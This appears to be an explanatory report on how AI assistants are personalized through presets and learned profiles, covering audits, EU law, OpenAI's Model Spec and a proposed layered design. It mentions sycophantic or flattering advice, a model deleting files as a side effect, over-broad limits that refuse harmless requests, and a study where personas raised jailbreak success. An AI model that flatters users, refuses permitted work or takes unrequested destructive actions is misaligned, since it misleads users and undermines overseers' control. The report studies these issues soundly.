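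Neumann and colleagues propose that every company keep a record of what changed, when, why and who approved it. In their survey, 55% of those who answered the question wanted information about system prompts when the system was updated. For presets, a company could also rerun a fixed set of questions after each update and publish the answers that changed. Someone who had picked "cautious" could then see whether the assistant still warned people with less than a year's savings. The company could not publish such a list for each learned profile without revealing information about the user, but it could show each user how the answers from her own profile had changed.

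### What companies publish and what EU law requires

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting its abilities and the results of safety tests. If the card gives only one set of results per model, readers can't tell whether Cynical refuses dangerous requests as reliably as Default does, or whether a profile makes the model's advice more reckless. According to Neumann and colleagues, developers rarely report systematic evaluations of how system prompts affect behaviour, although broader tests may capture some of the effect.

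OpenAI says personalities leave ChatGPT's safety rules unchanged, which may be true but isn't safe to assume. In one comparison in *Persona Non Grata*, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 3.3% of the time with no persona and 17.3% with personas in the system prompt. Those personas aren't ChatGPT's presets, which OpenAI presumably designed more carefully. OpenAI could settle the question by reporting safety test results for each base style in a system card.

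Cards could also cover memory with a reasonable amount of testing. For example, a company could test each of the seven base styles without a profile and with each of eight invented profiles. At 300 questions per combination, this would take 18,900 questions. The test would show whether any preset or common kind of profile changes the results enough to need closer study, though it would not show how the assistant treats every real user.

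EU law requires audits of some online services, but not of presets or profiles as such. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditors access to relevant data and premises, and publish the report. The auditors judge whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks its service creates for society and offering a feed that isn't based on profiling. These rules cover an assistant only if the European Commission designates it, or a service that includes it, as very large.

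The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models themselves and to document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It doesn't explicitly require them to repeat those tests under each personality or with a learned profile. A company could therefore comply by testing the model alone, even though the woman gets advice from that model combined with a preset, her typed instructions and several months of memories.

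## Fixed limits and designs that combine the two

An audit is simpler when some behaviour is supposed to be the same under every preset and profile, because any departure is then a fault. Companies already set fixed limits of this kind. For example, ChatGPT is supposed to refuse to help build a bomb whether the user has picked the Cynical preset or written a page of personal instructions. A company can offer both presets and personalization within the same limits, but it has to decide what the limits cover and which of the remaining behaviours to set through presets and which through profiles.

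### From "broad bounds" to the Model Spec

In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI announced an upgrade that would let people define their assistant's values "within broad bounds". It accepted that some assistants would give answers that other people, including its own staff, strongly disagreed with. It still wanted limits, because extreme customization could help malicious users and create sycophantic assistants that amplify people's existing beliefs. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues made a similar proposal that year in *Personalisation within bounds*, with national and company limits on what each user could choose.

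Most of the controls that OpenAI later released were style settings. The plan for values remains in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule in the Spec has a level of authority, which determines what a user must do to change it.

| Level | What it covers | How a user can change it |
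|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | Mainly catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking | Not at all |
| User-level defaults | Truthfulness and objectivity, among others | Only by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level defaults | Tone and style, among others | By an instruction, or implicitly through the conversation |

The two kinds of default roughly match value and style settings. OpenAI is fine with a model inferring from the way someone writes that they prefer short answers, but it doesn't want truthfulness to "quietly drift based on vibes".

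The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI organized it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance, and the assistant's style should now adapt to what people prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the levels of authority essentially unchanged from the previous version.

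### What users may change now

In March, OpenAI said that users who want "a different factual stance" can get one by asking explicitly, which is useful for fiction or for practising a debate. The woman who is thinking of resigning could tell ChatGPT to assume that her business will succeed, and she would know that its answers rested on that assumption. She would not know this if the assistant had instead picked up her optimism from her messages.

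Politics works in much the same way, with an objective point of view as the default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not choose one by guessing what she wants to hear. Anthropic's opt-in rule for politics in Claude's memory reduces the risk of such guessing at an earlier stage.

OpenAI has also limited itself by promising never to use its own system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It says it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. Tilting the woman's advice towards a lender that pays commission would break both commitments. But the promise about system messages covers only OpenAI's own products, so it would not stop a bank from writing a biased prompt for an assistant on its website.

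OpenAI can change the hard rules, though users can't. In October it downgraded the rule about controlling side effects, such as a model deleting files while carrying out a task, from a hard rule to a user-level default. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although an AI model that helped with the comparison judged that it made no practical difference.

Some limits also depend on age. OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18, and Meta holds its assistant to a film-rating standard for teenagers. As a result, a 15-year-old who picks the Candid preset may get a more guarded answer than an adult who picks it.

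Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the nearest equivalent to the Spec. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. With rules, a user can look up whether a hint is enough to change a behaviour. A character-based approach probably leaves more to the model's judgement, which may work better in unforeseen situations but makes it harder to predict what a setting can change.

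OpenAI defends its rules by arguing that intelligence alone can't settle which ethical trade-offs to make, and that people can argue about a published rule but not about an instruction to "be helpful and safe". This is a good argument for publishing the limits, but it is less persuasive as evidence that rules settle difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do when values really conflict.

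### Two proposals for sorting behaviours

Gârbacea divides an assistant's behaviours into three groups, mainly by whom they affect. The assistant can adapt its style freely. Value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users require safeguards, including a way to contest what the system has learned. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties must be the same for everyone, whatever the user asks for.

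This last group is stricter than OpenAI's rules, which let users explicitly override truthfulness. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Gârbacea would presumably let a novelist ask for a character who makes a false medical claim, because the novelist isn't being misled. The two positions conflict when someone wants advice about her own life based on something false.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, focus instead on what information the assistant uses to personalize. Under what they call controlled personalization, an assistant can often safely use low-stakes preferences such as tone, length and terminology. It needs stronger consent, more transparency and better ways to delete data before it uses health information, inferences about a user's politics or religion, signs of vulnerability, or predictions about how someone will behave when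 the stakes are high.

The proposals work best together. Gârbacea's groups determine how much of an answer may vary, and controlled personalization determines which facts about the user may change it. A user who says she is a pacifist can reasonably expect career advice that takes this into account, but an assistant that inferred it from her reading list would need her permission before using it.

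Zhou and colleagues also argue that limits should come before preferences instead of competing with them. If *A* is the set of possible answers, the system first keeps only those that satisfy every limit that applies:

*A*_ok = {*a* in *A* : *a* satisfies every active limit}.

It then picks the answer in *A*_ok that best suits the user. Suppose there are two possible answers about the woman's business plan. A flattering one scores 0.4 for truthfulness and 1.0 for how much she will like it, while a frank one scores 0.9 and 0.4. If the system averages the two scores, it picks the flattering answer, by 0.70 to 0.65. If it first excludes every answer that scores below 0.8 for truthfulness, only the frank one remains.

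The drawback is that somebody has to choose the 0.8. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a system may refuse harmless requests if its limits are too broad, and that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision.

### Three hard cases

#### A medical prognosis

A man whose cancer has spread asks what to expect from his treatment. The assistant must not tell him that he will probably recover if he probably won't, but this doesn't settle whether it should volunteer survival figures, which some patients want and others don't. "Answer only what I ask" is a value setting because it changes what he learns, not just how gently he learns it.

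Gârbacea's scheme puts parts of this answer in all three groups. The wording can vary, the emotional setting calls for safeguards, and the facts are fixed. Safety-critical information is also fixed, so if he mentions a fever during chemotherapy, the assistant should tell him to get urgent medical help even if he has asked not to hear bad news.

Controlled personalization adds that the assistant shouldn't conclude from a few anxious messages that he can't handle the figures. It could ask him once and remember the answer. This matters because an assistant can leave out the figures without writing anything false, so an auditor who checked only for false statements would miss the omission.

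#### Religious advice

Suppose someone who rejects interest-bearing loans on religious grounds asks an assistant how to pay for a course. If she has told the assistant about her belief, a useful answer takes it into account from the start. If the assistant has only guessed her religion from her name and her recipes, it should ask her before relying on that guess. OpenAI's rules and both proposals support this approach.

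Fixed limits are less helpful when the advice affects another person. Suppose a father's religious community expects him to cut off contact with a son who has left the faith, and he asks how to do it kindly. Gârbacea would not let a user's preferences override protection for third parties. But people disagree about whether cutting off contact is harm or a legitimate religious practice, so whoever classifies the request takes a side. Gârbacea suggests settling such boundaries through transparent deliberation that people can contest. That is sensible, but an assistant still needs a way to answer in the meantime.

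#### Risk in financial advice

The woman's savings would last eight months if she resigned and the business earned nothing, or sixteen if it covered half her expenses. These figures should be the same under every preset and profile. How much weight to give the risk of running out is partly her decision, although her partner also has to live with the result.

Gârbacea says financial advice should reflect a person's circumstances and tolerance for risk, but notes that this tolerance properly varies with the situation. A single number inferred from past chats would therefore be a poor guide. Under controlled personalization, a guess that a user is bold, based on some angry messages she wrote, would count as a high-stakes prediction, and the assistant could not use it without her clear consent.

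A user may be willing to take a risk she can't afford. A risk setting should change what the assistant recommends but never the calculation behind it, and an assistant on a "bold" preset still has to tell her when the money would run out.

### A layered design, step by step

These cases suggest a design with four layers. No company described here sells it, although most of the parts exist.

1. **Fixed limits.** The company publishes a short list of behaviour that no setting changes. For advice about big decisions, it includes accurate figures, a mention of every serious risk, and a ban on hiding a commercial interest.
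2. **A short menu for value settings.** The user picks one of a few presets, each with a description precise enough for an outsider to predict the advice.
3. **Fine control for style.** She can set bluntness, warmth and length separately, or let the system learn them, because a mistake is easy to notice and cheap to correct.
4. **An editable profile.** The system keeps a list of facts about her, with the date and source of each one. It may use relevant facts in its answers and recommend a value preset, but the preset changes only when she confirms it.

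For decisions about leaving a job, the menu might look like this.

| Preset | Recommends leaving when savings cover | Advice to someone with eight months of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12 months of expenses | Keep the job and test the business at weekends |
| Balanced | 6 months | Leave, and review the decision when three months of savings remain |
| Bold | 3 months | Leave, and put more of the savings into the business |

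The thresholds are invented, and real presets would need to cover far more than resignations. But a person can check a threshold against her own judgement.

The first time the woman asks whether to resign, the assistant recommends a preset before it answers. It suggests Cautious because she wrote in the spring that she wouldn't leave without a year's expenses saved. Recommended privacy profiles can sway people as well as save them work, so the assistant also shows what Balanced would advise. She can confirm Cautious, pick another preset or use the standard adviser. If she doesn't choose, she gets the standard adviser, which is the same for everyone and whose text is public.

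She confirms the Cautious preset and turns bluntness up. The assistant answers briefly that she has eight months of savings, less than the twelve she set as her target, and should keep the job for now. She also adds to her profile that the money she sends her parents is fixed, and from then on the assistant counts it as an expense under every preset.

She switches to Bold on the night of the quarrel with her manager. The assistant reminds her of her rule and then does as she asks. The new Spec takes a similar approach. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants a model to help someone reflect before she sends an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

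The assistant could apply Bold to that conversation only and ask her the next day whether to keep it. This would protect her from a decision made on one bad evening, but it would also undo her choice, which is uncomfortably close to what the Amsterdam court told Meta to stop doing. In a fair version, the assistant would tell her immediately that the change was temporary and let her make it permanent with one tap.

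The profile needs limits on where its facts can appear as well as on what they change. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the Spec's new memory rules, gives the example of a user who has told the model she is pregnant. A draft to her colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy. By the same rule, if she has told the assistant she is thinking of leaving her job, a progress report it writes for her manager shouldn't hint at that.

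### Layers that interact

In today's assistants, the text of the layers usually ends up in the same prompt, even if the settings page shows them separately. In OpenAI's example about a job interview, the warmer answer lost two practical recommendations. If the woman turns up the warmth, her answer could lose the Cautious preset's warning in the same way.

A company could reduce this problem by generating the recommendation without any style settings, then rewording it to match them. Software would check that the reworded version kept the verdict and the serious risks. This takes more computing, and the checker would probably be another language model, which could also make mistakes.

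Adding three value presets to ChatGPT's current style menu would make 3 × 567 = 1,701 combinations. An auditor could still test every pair of settings with 21 well-chosen combinations, but these tests would not cover the profile.

The system also has to recognize when a value preset applies. A request for a resignation letter could be a writing task or the last step of a decision worth reconsidering. Zhou and colleagues point out that safeguards never switch on if the system treats a risky request as routine, and that the system becomes obstructive if it treats a routine request as risky. They suggest testing with pairs of nearly identical requests in different circumstances. For example, one user asking for the letter might have a signed contract for a new job, and another might have only a business plan.

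### Memory against the preset

OpenAI warns that a saved memory can weaken a ChatGPT personality, and the layered design would have the same weakness. According to KIberblick, the new Spec says that an inferred preference must never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. A one-off request should not become a lasting preference either, and the model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred.

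If OpenAI's models followed these rules, a guess that the woman is bold could not outweigh a preset she had confirmed. However, the rule about inferences doesn't cover conflicts between two explicit statements, as when she tells the assistant in March to be encouraging and picks Cautious in June. It is also unclear whether picking a preset from a menu counts as an explicit instruction. The design therefore needs its own rule. For example, the confirmed preset could determine what the assistant recommends, and the assistant could tell her about the conflict.

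A profile can also bias advice without contradicting anything. If it contains three hopeful messages about possible customers and none of her doubts, even a cautious adviser will reason from overly optimistic information. Under the Spec, models should give complete and correct answers to questions about how they used context. That would help her notice the missing doubts, but only if she thought to ask. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

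### Who draws the line

In a layered design, the company's classification of a behaviour determines how much control the user has over it. The system can learn style preferences silently, but it needs the user's confirmation to change a value setting. The user cannot change fixed limits.

The October update shows how contentious this can be. OpenAI said it was retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that the deleted material included principles about loving humanity and being curious, which "are not mere stylistic preferences". The objection seems right at least for love of humanity, because an adviser that cares about any employees the woman might later have may advise her differently from one that doesn't.

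OpenAI recognized the problem in 2023, when it wrote that setting all the limits on its own would fail its commitment to avoid an "undue concentration of power". Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding AI rules democratically. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed parts of it where they didn't. These are real consultations, but staff from across OpenAI still approve the final text, and broad agreement among 1,000 people is little guide to the case of the father whose son has left the faith. Zhou and colleagues leave open who should have this authority.

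Outsiders can check part of the classification by testing whether a supposed style setting changes the assistant's recommendation. They can't test a fixed limit this way because there is no second setting to compare. A user who thinks a limit is wrong can complain to the company or switch to another assistant.
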